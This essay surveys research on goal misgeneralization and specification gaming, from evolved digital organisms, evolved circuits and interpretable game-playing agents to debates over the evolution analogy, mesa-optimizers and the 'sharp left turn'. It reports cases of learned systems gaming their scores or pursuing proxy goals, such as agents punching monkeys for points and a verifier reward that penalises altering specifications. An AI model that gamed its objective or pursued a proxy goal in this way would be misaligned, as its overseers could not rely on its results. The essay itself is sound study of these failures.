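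Each organism's bonus doubled for every trail cell it visited and halved for every step into an empty cell. The researchers expected the best organisms to overshoot the end of the trail by one cell, which would halve their bonus. Organisms in several populations did that. In one of 50 populations, however, an organism evolved that did not overshoot on trails with right turns. It counted its steps and turned back after 127.

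The organism evolved on only four trails, two with left turns and two with right turns. Its program exited its counting loop when the count reached 128, a number it obtained from the position of one of its own instructions. That count suited both right-turn trails, which had 127 steps remaining after the third turn. On left-turn trails, the program used a different routine and still stepped off the end.

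Grabowski and colleagues then tried the organism on four trails that it had not met in evolution:

| New trail | What the organism did | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar right-turn trail, made longer | Followed the trail but turned back before the end | Goal misgeneralization, arguably |
| Familiar left-turn trail, made longer | Followed it to the end and stepped one cell off | Success, with the usual small penalty |
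| Unfamiliar left-turn trail | Turned the wrong way at the first turn and soon stopped | Capability failure |
| Unfamiliar right-turn trail | Followed it to the end but failed to reproduce | Capability failure |

On the longer right-turn trail, the organism could still follow food and obey turn signals, but it turned back at the old distance. Walking that distance and walking to the end had earned the same bonus during evolution, much as reaching cell 10 and reaching the coin had in the corridor. The organism had more information than the position-only table. It could detect that there was still food under it, and it could have found the end by stepping off the trail, as it did on left-turn trails.

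The organism's other failures weaken the case that it had acquired a wrong goal. On every earlier trail, the first turn had come after two or three steps. On the unfamiliar left-turn trail it did not, and the program went into an endless loop. On the unfamiliar right-turn trail the organism appeared to succeed, but its program never left the counting loop and so never reached the instruction that completes reproduction. An organism that depended this much on familiar openings had few general skills to direct towards any goal. It may equally have turned back early because it was running a fixed routine to its end. Lehman and colleagues call the step counter a valid and elegant solution, which is fair for the trails it evolved on.

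Genetic programming has a similar standard problem, the Santa Fe ant trail, which John Koza made well known in the early 1990s. A simulated ant moves on a 32-by-32 grid with 89 pieces of food along a winding trail with gaps. It can move forward, turn, and check whether the cell in front contains food, and its score is the amount it eats in a limited time. In 2002, Ibrahim Kushchu used the problem to examine how brittle evolved programs are. He argued for evolving ants on a range of trails and testing them on trails they had not encountered.

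An ant that gets lost at an unfamiliar gap shows a capability failure, and it is safest to classify poor results on new trails this way. However, the amount of food eaten cannot rule out a wrong goal. To show that an ant had acquired one, researchers would need to plot its path and find that it competently went somewhere else, such as along the course of the old trail. If the ant had memorised that course and its designer wanted a general trail follower, the case would already be specification gaming.

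### A network with almost nothing in it

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks in the experiment where food and poison alternated. According to Lehman and colleagues, these networks scored well with almost no connections or internal neurons, and without using most of their sensory inputs, so the experiment is less relevant here than it first appears.

If someone had shuffled the items, a strictly alternating network would have eaten about half the food and half the poison. Under the published experiment's scoring, it would have scored 0.5 on average, the same as a network that ate everything or nothing. By the standard applied to the program with four stored answers, this is specification gaming, because the designers wanted networks that learned about food and these networks did not do so even in training. Their behavior on shuffled items would still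 look like a capability failure, since they would no longer be doing anything useful.

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, presented the items in random order. The networks then evolved many more connections, with a median of 82 when the researchers selected only for performance and 35.5 when they also selected for few connections. The intended task needed a real network, but the shortcut would have fitted in a two-row table (skip after eating, eat after skipping), so the exploit depended very little on the neural network.

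### Which training objectives permit the wrong goal

A theoretical result covers tables and networks alike. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, compare two objectives for training on many levels. Under the usual one, maximum expected value, the learner maximises its average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Under minimax expected regret, it minimises its worst shortfall on any level. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the learner's own return:

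$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's policy, $\theta$ is a level, and $V$ is the expected return under the true goal.

They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy does badly on the true goal. In the corridor, a level with the learner in cell 5 and the coin in cell 2 is distinguishing, but one with the coin in cell 10 is not. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training. Since training is rarely perfect, they assume it may return any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible score, with returns scaled between 0 and 1.

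If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, maximum expected value permits goal misgeneralization. The proof uses a policy that pursues the proxy on every level. This policy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on distinguishing ones, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance $\varepsilon$. In the corridor, with the coin in cell 2, the best return from cell 5 is 0.9² = 0.81, and "right" earns nothing. If 1% of training levels are like this, "right" loses 0.0081 on average, so training with a tolerance of 0.01 may produce it. If no training levels are like this, even perfect optimisation can produce the wrong goal.

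Minimax expected regret removes that possibility. An imagined adversary picks the level on which the policy has the most regret, so rare levels count as much as common ones. Against "right", it would always choose the level with the coin in cell 2, where the regret is 0.81. A policy that walks to the coin has no regret on any level, so the minimum is zero, and any policy within 0.01 of that minimum must come within 0.01 of the best return on every level. Such a policy will also do almost as well as possible after deployment, provided the new levels are among those the adversary could choose.

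The proof does not assume a neural network. It covers every policy that assigns action probabilities to each combination of level and state, provided the numbers of levels, states and actions are finite. The position-and-coin table is one such policy. The main proof also assumes that the policy observes the level, which the position-only table does not. For learners with partial information, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, which allows for the regret that even the best policy with the same information cannot avoid.

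The negative result describes what training permits, but it does not predict that a particular learner will learn the proxy, because the proof leaves out inductive bias. The position-and-coin table should be fairly resistant to it if training runs long enough and includes even a few levels that distinguish the proxy from the goal, because each level has its own entries, which experience on common levels cannot overwrite. A network is open to such overwriting because it shares its weights across levels.

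The positive result also depends on conditions that are hard to meet in practice. The designer must be able to train on distinguishing levels and reward the right behaviour there. The adversary needs the best return possible on each level, or a good estimate of it. An adversary that selected levels only for low returns might keep choosing ones where the coin is out of reach, and the learner would learn nothing from them.

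Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both objectives, but only with neural networks. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, ordinary training on a random mix of levels failed unless at least about 10% of them had the cheese elsewhere. Methods that selected high-regret levels succeeded with 1%. But in a version of the keys-and-chests game, one such method did worse than ordinary training. It used the highest return seen so far to estimate the best possible return, and this estimate was poor on levels where success was rare.

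### What recent work on networks adds

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how networks choose between objects after training. The agents learned to reach an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, and many then trained on another object. The researchers offered each of 108 agents every possible pair of 24 objects, including colours and shapes absent from training.

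The choices were surprisingly orderly. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, fitted on three quarters of the pairs. These scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Goals from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences. Shape generally mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had followed colour when offered the yellow gem. The two experiments used different objects and mazes, so their results do not contradict each other, but neither preference can be assumed to hold for networks in general.

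An ordinary table could not behave like this, because it has a separate row for each object. It would have no trained entry for an object with a new colour, and learning about a second object would not change the first one's entries. But the effects may not require a large network. Brown and Young reproduced many of the preferences with a model that has only a few adjustable variables, trained by gradient ascent through the same stages. They fitted the model to data from networks, so this is only a hint that much simpler learners might acquire and keep goals in similar ways.

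### An experiment with programs and networks

There is little evidence from learners without neural networks. The corridor is a constructed example, and the proof shows only what is possible. The best observed case is one organism on one lengthened trail, and its classification is open to dispute. The demonstrations with many agents and systematic tests all use neural networks.

A better experiment would use the maze with cheese in the corner. Genetic programming would evolve programs from symbols that include "towards the cheese" and "towards the corner", while small networks would learn from the same two pieces of information. The researchers would vary the share of training levels with the cheese elsewhere from zero to 10%. On new levels, they would record whether each learner reached the cheese, reached the corner or got lost, and compare each learner's success with that of a learner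 that cannot detect the cheese. The number of pieces of food collected or the average reward would not distinguish a wrong goal from a lost skill.

The researchers should also reverse the inductive bias by testing two versions of the programming language. In one, "towards the corner" would be a single symbol and "towards the cheese" would take three, and in the other these lengths would be swapped. If programs went to the corner mainly when that was the shorter expression, this would be direct evidence that a preference for simplicity can produce a wrong goal without a network. If they mostly got lost under both versions, goal misgeneralization might depend on an ability to generalise that networks have and short evolved programs usually lack.

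Grabowski and colleagues' experiment would be even easier to extend. Researchers could evolve several hundred populations on trails of one fixed length, select every organism that stops exactly at the end, and run each on longer trails that begin like the ones it evolved on. That would show whether turning back at the old distance is common or peculiar to one population.

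## Natural evolution as evidence about wrong goals

Natural selection works without a gradient, and it has produced animals that hunt, court and plan. Many of them now live in conditions their ancestors never encountered, so people can observe what their goals lead them to do there.

Writers on AI alignment mostly use humans as their example. Selection favours genes that raise *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly how successfully an organism passes on copies of its genes through its offspring and other relatives. People mostly want other things, such as food, sex, friendship and status. Among early humans, those wants usually led to children. Many people now use contraception to have sex without having children.

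Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar point about taste in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. Human taste buds are adapted to a world where people were close to starving and ate foods such as apples and roast rabbit, but chocolate is now cheap.

### How selection could produce other wants

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, built a general account of learned goals around this kind of mismatch. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. Plants resemble the bottle cap, since they carry out responses that selection has tuned. Human brains do search, so there are two optimizers and two objectives:

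$$\theta^*=\arg\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right],\qquad \pi_\theta=\arg\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi\mid\theta)\right]$$

For evolution, $\theta$ is the genome, $\pi_\theta$ is the behaviour it leads to, and $O_{\text{base}}$ is fitness. The brain chooses behaviour to maximise its own objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Selection acts only on behaviour, so two brains with different objectives do equally well if they behave alike in the conditions where selection takes place.

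A substitute objective may even have an advantage. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can avoid the injury without that calculation. Early humans also had no evidence that DNA existed, so the genome would have had to specify the concept in advance for them to want to spread it. Food and pain are much easier to specify because the senses detect them directly.

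Some critics argue that this last point explains the mismatch, since selection can only favour traits that vary, and no early human could have valued genetic fitness without the concept. But early humans did understand children and grandchildren. Someone who wanted as many grandchildren as possible would probably have left more descendants than someone with the usual mixture of wants, yet selection did not make that desire dominant.

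Hubinger and colleagues also offer a toy model of why selection would build brains that search at all. They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining candidates. Suppose the outer search has $P$ bits to spend and the organism faces $N$ situations, each needing a different response. Building a brain that can do $x$ bits of its own searching costs $f(x)$. The total optimisation available in each situation is then

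$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

The first term is divided among all the situations, but the brain can use all of $x$ in each one it meets. If $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x)=x^2$, the best $x$ is $N/2$. With 10 situations, ready-made responses contribute 997.5 bits and the brain's own search only 5. With 100 situations, the figures are 75 and 50, so a varied world favours brains that search.

By their definition, a table that learns each output separately can never be an optimizer, but the shortest program that solves a task might be one, so their theory does not require a neural network.

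In 2022 essays that Byrnes quotes in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that abilities carry over to new conditions better than aims do. A false belief leads to failed predictions in any environment, so people keep getting evidence against it. Nothing similar corrects an aim that matched the training objective only in training. Human reasoning therefore carried over from the savanna to the Moon landings, while human behaviour moved further from maximising fitness. They expect a "sharp left turn" in AI, when a system's abilities suddenly broaden but its apparent alignment does not carry over to the new conditions.

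*Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (Soares, 2022) separates two claims. The weaker claim is that people regularly trade fitness against other things they value. This is hard to deny. Byrnes notes, for example, that people do not bid their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. Most of the dispute is about the stronger claim, that if an AI valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but do not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny.

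### Beetles and beer bottles

Biologists have found mismatches like the one seen in contraception in much simpler animals, so the problem is not peculiar to humans, even though contraception itself depends on human culture and planning. In 2002 Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman described these mismatches as *evolutionary traps*. An animal relies on a cue that used to predict a good outcome. People then change the environment so quickly that the cue no longer predicts that outcome, but the animal keeps following it and survives or reproduces less well.

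Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, reported that males of an Australian jewel beetle tried to mate with discarded beer bottles. They suggested that the beetles responded to the colour of the glass and to light reflected from its small bumps, which resembled reflections from the beetle's pitted surface. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their account of a small field test, in which they put four bottles on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes. In all, six males mounted the bottles, and none left until the researchers removed it. Another male stayed on his bottle while ants bit his genitals.

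In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, one of the two researchers explains that males of many species make mating errors because sperm takes little energy to produce. Selection could therefore favour a crude cue. Suppose, for illustration, that a male that mounts anything brown and bumpy mates with ten females in a season, while a male that checks more carefully loses time and mates with nine. Selection favours the crude male until bottles make him miss more than one mating in ten. Real males could also lose their lives, since ants dragged them off the bottles and left pieces of many beetles on the ground.

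The behaviour did no harm before there were bottles, and males still found, mounted and held on to their targets. That fits goal misgeneralization better than capability failure. But a fixed response to a cue also explains it, much as a fixed "right" response explained the program's behaviour in the corridor. The field test was too small to separate the effects of the colour and the bumps, but it leaves little doubt that males courted bottles, which is the only finding the argument relies on.

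### Does selection have a goal to miss?

Specification gaming and goal misgeneralization both compare a system's behaviour with what its designer intended, but natural selection has no designer. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* raises this objection and describes the usual fix, which is to treat selection as a *loss function*, the score that training is meant to reduce. The claim then becomes that selecting creatures by a criterion does not necessarily produce creatures that want to satisfy it.

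That claim does not depend on anyone's intention. But without an intention, there is no gap between what somebody specified and what they meant, and the only standard for a gene's success is whether it spreads. Natural evolution therefore provides no evidence about specification gaming.

Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that fitness measures how strongly selection acts and is not what selection targets. Selection favoured particular traits, such as a liking for sweet food and for sex, and people still have them. On this reading, the human case may be weak evidence that such traits generalise robustly.

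Byrnes answers with a story in which humans do have a designer. 100,000 years ago, a demigod called Ev designs humans and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She cannot make them want fitness itself, so she gives them a learning algorithm and sensible drives, including pain to prevent injury and a taste for sugar. She tests the design in Africa, adjusts it, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, hormonal birth control, and people exploring video-game landscapes from their sofas. The drives still work as she built them, but they lead to behaviour she could hardly have predicted.

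The story answers the objection that the outcome went against nobody's intention. It cannot show how badly things went, because Ev is fictional and her judgment of the outcome depends on the goal a reader assigns her. Byrnes accepts this limit and draws the lesson that a competent designer can specify every drive and still be surprised.

### Genomes and lifetimes

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that evolution and AI training have different structures. Selection changes genomes, and genomes specify a brain that then learns on its own. Pope estimates that a brain makes about two updates a second, or 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while selection makes one small adjustment. He argues that what other animals learn is lost when they die, while humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning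 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

Pope concludes that the sudden rise in human abilities came from removing a bottleneck that AI development does not have. Developers already use most of their computing power to train one large model, and they do not discard billions of learning steps after each small change to the design.

He also argues that comparing the behaviour of modern people and early humans does not show how a single trained system's aims generalise. Tests for goal misgeneralization put the same trained learner in new conditions, but people born today never learned in the ancestral environment. They are a fresh training run on different data. A closer human counterpart to moving the coin in CoinRun would be an adult forager who moves to a modern city.

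One reply treats the genome as the learner. Selection shaped the genome in one set of conditions, and nearly the same genome now builds capable people in another, where they have fewer children than they could. On this view, something fixed did move to new conditions. The disagreement is then about whether AI training is more like evolution or more like learning within a lifetime. Pope has a good case that it is more like lifetime learning, because gradient descent adjusts a network directly, as learning adjusts a brain, whereas selection changes the brain only through the genome.

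This objection largely does not apply to the beetles. A male jewel beetle probably recognises females by an inherited response, with little opportunity to learn what they look like. If so, the response that now leads him to the bottle is the same one that selection shaped before glass existed.

Two replies from 2023 dispute other parts of Pope's argument. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* says that his standard would rule out almost every historical comparison, because the mechanism behind a past event rarely applies directly to AI. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* calls his account of evolutionary history misleading, including the claim that other animals pass information between generations only through genes. Young chimpanzees, for instance, learn to use tools by watching their elders. Neither reply shows that evolution is a good guide to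 how suddenly AI might change, but the first does support its more limited use as an example of what selection can produce.

### Engineers in the place of evolution

Byrnes also rejects evolution as a model of how people will build advanced AI, though he shares some of Yudkowsky's worries. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he says the analogy has three ingredients: an outer algorithm searches for an inner one, the outer algorithm does most of the design work, and the inner one is intelligent by itself once the search ends. He doubts that all three will be true at once.

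His main reason is that automated search suits algorithms that are very complicated but take little compute to run. An image classifier is one example, because it has to capture what trucks look like from every side. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run and rest on fairly simple principles, so people write them by hand. In his preferred comparison, engineers take the place of evolution, the code they write corresponds to the genome, the training run to a human lifetime, and the trained system to an adult.

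This is an objection to forecasting AI from human history. Byrnes expects difficult problems with learned goals under either comparison. It is a weaker objection to the claim that a search without a gradient can produce creatures with unexpected aims, because that claim is about the past.

### Are humans a failure by evolution's measure?

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. He says humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species, measured by copies of their genes. There are about eight billion people and at most a few hundred thousand of any other great ape. He also argues that if intelligence tended to turn species away from reproduction, archaeologists should have found the ruins of intelligent species that died out, but they have found none.

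The missing ruins are weak evidence because a technological species seems to have evolved on Earth only once, and zero failures in one attempt is compatible with a high failure rate. The population figure is much stronger evidence. The main objection to it is that Cannell chose the wrong measure. Commenters on his essay argue that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, whether or not the total grows.

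The two measures can conflict, because a gene can reach a 100% share of the population while its number of copies falls towards zero. Suppose each generation of a species replaces itself exactly. A new gene lets its carriers leave 5% more offspring than non-carriers, but as it spreads it lowers everyone's offspring, by 10% once every individual has it. Carriers always leave more offspring than non-carriers, so the gene spreads to the whole population. Each generation is then 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times the size of the last, and after another 50 generations only about 6% of the population remains.

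Cannell replies that selection also acts between groups and species, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure. His critics answer that selection within a population accounts for nearly all adaptation, and that people knowingly pass up chances to have more children.

The two sides are partly discussing different things, since Cannell's figures measure results and Soares's modest claim is about what people want. A program can get good results while having the wrong goal, as the corridor program did in training. But Cannell's evidence does weaken the stronger claim, because creatures with substitute aims have so far done extremely well by the original criterion.

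Whether they will continue to do so is uncertain. Birth rates in many countries are below the roughly 2.1 children per woman needed to keep a population stable. If a desire for children is partly heritable, selection should gradually make it more common. Technology and culture may change too quickly for that selection to matter.

### The neural network is still there

Natural evolution is limited evidence in the dispute about causes, because a brain is also a neural network. It is far less readable than most artificial networks, whose weights developers can at least inspect. The outer search in human evolution did not use a gradient, but learning during a lifetime could follow something like one. An advocate of the strong opacity view can therefore accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about contraception without giving up that view.

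The beetles are a closer comparison than humans to systems without neural networks, though they still have neurons. Their brains are tiny beside a human's, and because their responses are inherited, learning is less likely to explain their mistakes.

Julius Adler showed in 1969 that the gut bacterium *E. coli* swims towards certain chemicals it cannot use as food, including a close relative of the sugar galactose. The bacterium compares the concentration around it with the concentration a moment earlier, and changes direction less often when the concentration is rising. This usually takes it to food, but it works just as well at taking the bacterium to the useless chemicals Adler tested.

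In that case, the search used no gradient and produced no neural network, but the bacterium doesn't have much of a goal. Hubinger and colleagues would not count it as an optimizer, and someone on the faulty-test side could call it a device responding to a misleading input. In these natural examples, the evidence for a goal weakens as the nervous system gets simpler.

### What would change people's minds

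Researchers could test Hubinger and colleagues' explanation directly in simulation by evolving agents that sense food, mates and how many living descendants they have, then changing the simulated world so that food and mates no longer predict descendants. If the agents pursued descendants directly, the human mismatch would look like the result of missing information, and developers might hope to avoid a similar mismatch in an AI by giving it good information about what they want. If the agents kept following food and mates, the evidence that selection favors convenient substitutes would be much stronger.

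Pope says that to repeat evolution's mechanism, an AI developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it about a billion times more optimisation power than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. A training method with those features should change his view. A commenter on his essay asks whether training language models to reason at great length already comes close. Another replies that such training can respond to the content of the reasoning, whereas selection cannot respond to the content of an animal's experiences. The same commenter adds that the model keeps its representation of human values from one problem to the next.

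Under Pope's argument, evidence from single training runs counts for more than anything in human history. Large and frequent changes in the goals of trained networks would be evidence against his optimism, and the CoinRun agent is a small example. Byrnes's engineering objection would no longer apply if developers began to use automated search to discover their learning algorithms.

Cannell has said that if he were wrong, he would have expected to see traces of intelligent species that stopped reproducing. He rejects predictions of human extinction as evidence because they are circular. One of his critics would reconsider if a simulation or a convincing argument showed that a gene can spread when it helps the whole species but leaves its carriers with fewer offspring. A human population that kept shrinking by choice for generations would also count against Cannell's view, although it could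 take centuries to distinguish that from a temporary dip.

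## Does a readable result make the failure easier to find and fix?

Biologists learned what male jewel beetles respond to by putting bottles on the ground and watching, because nobody could read the answer in a beetle's brain. An engineer who has evolved a short program can read its code. Reading the code might prevent gaming, help people find the cause of a failure, or let them verify a system before they use it.

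Several earlier cases suggest that readability doesn't prevent these failures. EURISKO's rules were readable, but one of them, H59, still inflated its own worth. The agent in the checkpoint example loops even though its table has only three entries. Selection and reward act on a candidate's score, which is the same whether or not anyone can read the candidate. A preference for short programs makes results easier to read, but it can also favour the wrong program, as in the corridor, where "right" was shorter than the program that went to the coin.

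Failures have been easier to diagnose in readable systems. Lenat could identify H59 and explain the exploit, and outside researchers could see that most of GenProg's patches only removed code. However, even with complete access to a design that has no neural network, researchers may still be unable to explain it.

### A circuit that its designer could not explain

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a genetic algorithm to configure a field-programmable gate array, a chip that its user can rewire by writing bits to its memory. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. Each cell could compute a simple logical function and exchange signals with its four neighbours. The genome was a string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, that set every function and connection.

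The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz square wave from a 10-kilohertz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock to time the input, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower wave lasts a million nanoseconds.

The computer configured the real chip with each of the 50 candidates in a generation, then played ten half-second tones in random order. The score was

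$$\text{fitness}\propto\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1}i_t-k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}}i_t\,\right|$$

where $i_t$ is the output voltage added up over tone $t$, $S_1$ is the set of five slow tones and $S_{10}$ the set of five fast ones. A circuit scored well if its average output differed between the two.

Thompson adjusted the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ until a circuit that simply connected the input to the output scored zero. With both constants set to 1, quirks in the measurement gave such circuits some credit, and the search got stuck on them.

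By generation 220 the best circuit mostly copied its input. By generation 2,800 it worked except for rapid glitches on one tone. The last visible faults disappeared at about generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped the run at generation 5,000.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson used a program that held the output of one cell after another at a constant value and kept each change that did no harm. Only 32 cells were needed. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output. One computed a function but passed the result to no other cell, yet holding its output constant severely degraded the circuit. Thompson suspected that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

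Thompson found that the circuit worked perfectly across the 10-degree range the population was exposed to during evolution. When he warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the windows, the output flickered to the wrong voltage for a small fraction of the time. Retellings often make the circuit sound more fragile. Lehman and colleagues, for example, describe it as working only in the laboratory's specific temperature conditions.

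He also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

Thompson's circuit is a test of whether people can explain a design when they have all of it. It was hardly specification gaming, since the circuit did what Thompson wanted and he had not asked for one that would work on any chip.

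Thompson later studied the circuit again with Layzell, who evolved the radio. They drew the circuit as a logic diagram, simulated it, rebuilt it from separate chips, and monitored its power consumption and internal signals. Neither the simulation nor the rebuilt version could tell the tones apart.

On the original chip, the output changed only when the input dropped from high to low. The high phase lasts 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one. Within 20 nanoseconds of the start of that phase, all activity in the circuit appeared to stop. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of its end, the output settled at a voltage that depended on how long the phase had lasted. Something had stored the duration without any activity the researchers could detect. They guessed that a stray capacitance was slowly charging or discharging, but could not confirm it.

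They did explain much of the rest. The unconnected cells lay beside signal paths whose delays were critical, and varying those delays in simulation had a similar effect to disturbing the cells. They could also conclude that the circuit was very unlikely to drift into a fault after long use, because every high phase returned the logic to the same state. An engineer could rely on that conclusion without knowing how the circuit measured time.

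Other evolved circuits were hard to explain too. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Bird and Layzell had difficulty understanding how even their legitimate oscillators worked.

The 1,800 bits specify the design completely, but not how the silicon behaves when configured with it. Thompson's circuit was a white box in Pope and Belrose's sense, like neural networks. For the opacity view, the case suggests that the problem extends beyond neural networks. In any medium with enough detail to exploit, selection on results alone can produce a design that nobody understands.

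### Rules that are true only in order

A rule set can also depend on something outside its own text, as Babak Hodjat's suspiciously small solution to a multiplexer problem did. In a multiplexer, some inputs form an address, and the output must copy the data line at that address. With two address bits and four data lines, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible inputs.

Suppose each rule states a condition and an output of 1 or 0. If every rule has to be true by itself, the task takes eight rules, two for each of the four data lines, one for when the line is on and one for when it is off. If the software tries the rules in order and stops at the first match, five are enough. Four cover the lines that are on, and the fifth outputs 0 whatever the inputs are. The fifth rule is false when read alone, and it works only because the other four come first.

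Hodjat's evolved rules exploited the order of evaluation in a similar way, which his team discovered only by examining the code carefully. They had already verified the rules by testing every case, without understanding how the rules worked. Testing every case is feasible for a multiplexer with 64 possible inputs, or for the next larger one, which has 2,048, but a version with five address bits and 32 data lines has about 137 billion (2³⁷).

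### Code that does nothing

The useless code that builds up in genetic programming also makes programs harder to read. In the formula *x* × *x* + *x* + (*x* − *x*) × (…), the last bracket can contain almost anything without affecting the result, because *x* − *x* is zero.

One explanation is that padding protects a program from mutation. Suppose only ten of a program's instructions affect its result, and each copy has one random mutation. If the program consists of just those ten, every mutation hits one of them, but if it is padded to 100 instructions, only one mutation in ten does. The padded program therefore leaves more intact copies and spreads, although it scores no better. A person trying to understand it then has to read code that is 90% irrelevant.

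The obvious remedy is to delete a piece and see whether anything changes, as Thompson did with his cells. Ringer and Tokio (2026) apply this to decision trees, which choose an action by checking a series of simple conditions, in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*. Their trees come from trained neural networks and are often too large for people to understand reliably. They try an edit, run the policy again, and keep the edit only if a statistical test indicates that the policy is not meaningfully worse.

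Deletion tests have a blind spot, though. A branch that matters only in an emergency looks useless if no test run includes the emergency.

### The Pong player that watched its opponent

The best evidence that readability helps diagnosis comes from Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that people can inspect at each stage. Each agent lists the objects on the screen, computes relations between them, such as distance, and then picks a move. The researchers used gradient-based training to teach a small neural network to pick the move, then converted the network into a decision tree.

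In the game state they examined, the tree based its move on the vertical distance between the agent's paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The opponent is programmed to follow the ball with a slight delay. In a sample of play, the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle was 0.996, so tracking the opponent worked almost as well as tracking the ball. The ball also flickers, which may have made the opponent more reliable to track.

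To check this interpretation, the researchers made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. The agent's score fell to the level of random play, as did the scores of ordinary deep networks trained on the same game. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influence a network's choice, had not revealed the problem because they marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sensible player.

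The researchers then removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which could play whether the opponent was visible or not.

Anyone could have hidden the opponent from a deep network, but the researchers had a reason to try it because they could read the tree. According to Delfosse and colleagues, nobody had reported this fault before, although Pong is among the simplest and most familiar games in the field. However, they were testing their own system, and one success does not show how often inspection would work.

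They call the fault goal misalignment. But hiding the opponent removed the agents' main cue, and the agents no longer played competently, which is closer to capability failure than to goal misgeneralization.

The same experiments confirm that readability does not prevent gaming. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but readable agents trained without human guidance learned to punch monkeys on the bottom floor, which earns more points.

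Understanding an agent did not guarantee a good repair either. In Skiing, the researchers wanted the agent to pass between pairs of flags, so they added a reward based on its horizontal distance from each flag in the next pair. The agent stopped between the flags, so they had to add a reward for speed. Ofria's digital organisms had also needed more than one repair.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) later tested these readable agents and others on about 30 altered versions of 17 Atari games. Most of the changes made the game easier, for example by making the cars that the player has to dodge stand still. Every type of agent did worse overall, while human players adapted far better. The readable agents lost the least, about 20% of their score, but they had still learned shortcuts. Their advantage may not come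 from readability, because they also receive human-defined relations between objects.

There is less evidence on whether people other than the designers can find faults by reading. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) argues that users of a readable scheduling program can trace the conditions behind each choice, but leaves studies with human subjects to future work. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites user studies in which people found decision trees easier to interpret than neural networks, but also Zachary Lipton's point that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact network. Because user studies are expensive, it proposes measuring the time and memory a policy needs to run. These measurements may track complexity, but they don't test whether a reader would notice that a Pong policy relies on the wrong object.

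### What a proof leaves open

Formal verification can cover every case when there are too many to test. The programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and software checks a proof that the program meets it for every permitted input. This is a much stronger guarantee than passing tests.

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a language model with seven billion weights to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and used the verifier as a source of reward. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the verifier, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also received 0 if it altered the specification's conditions or used certain commands to get around the proof.

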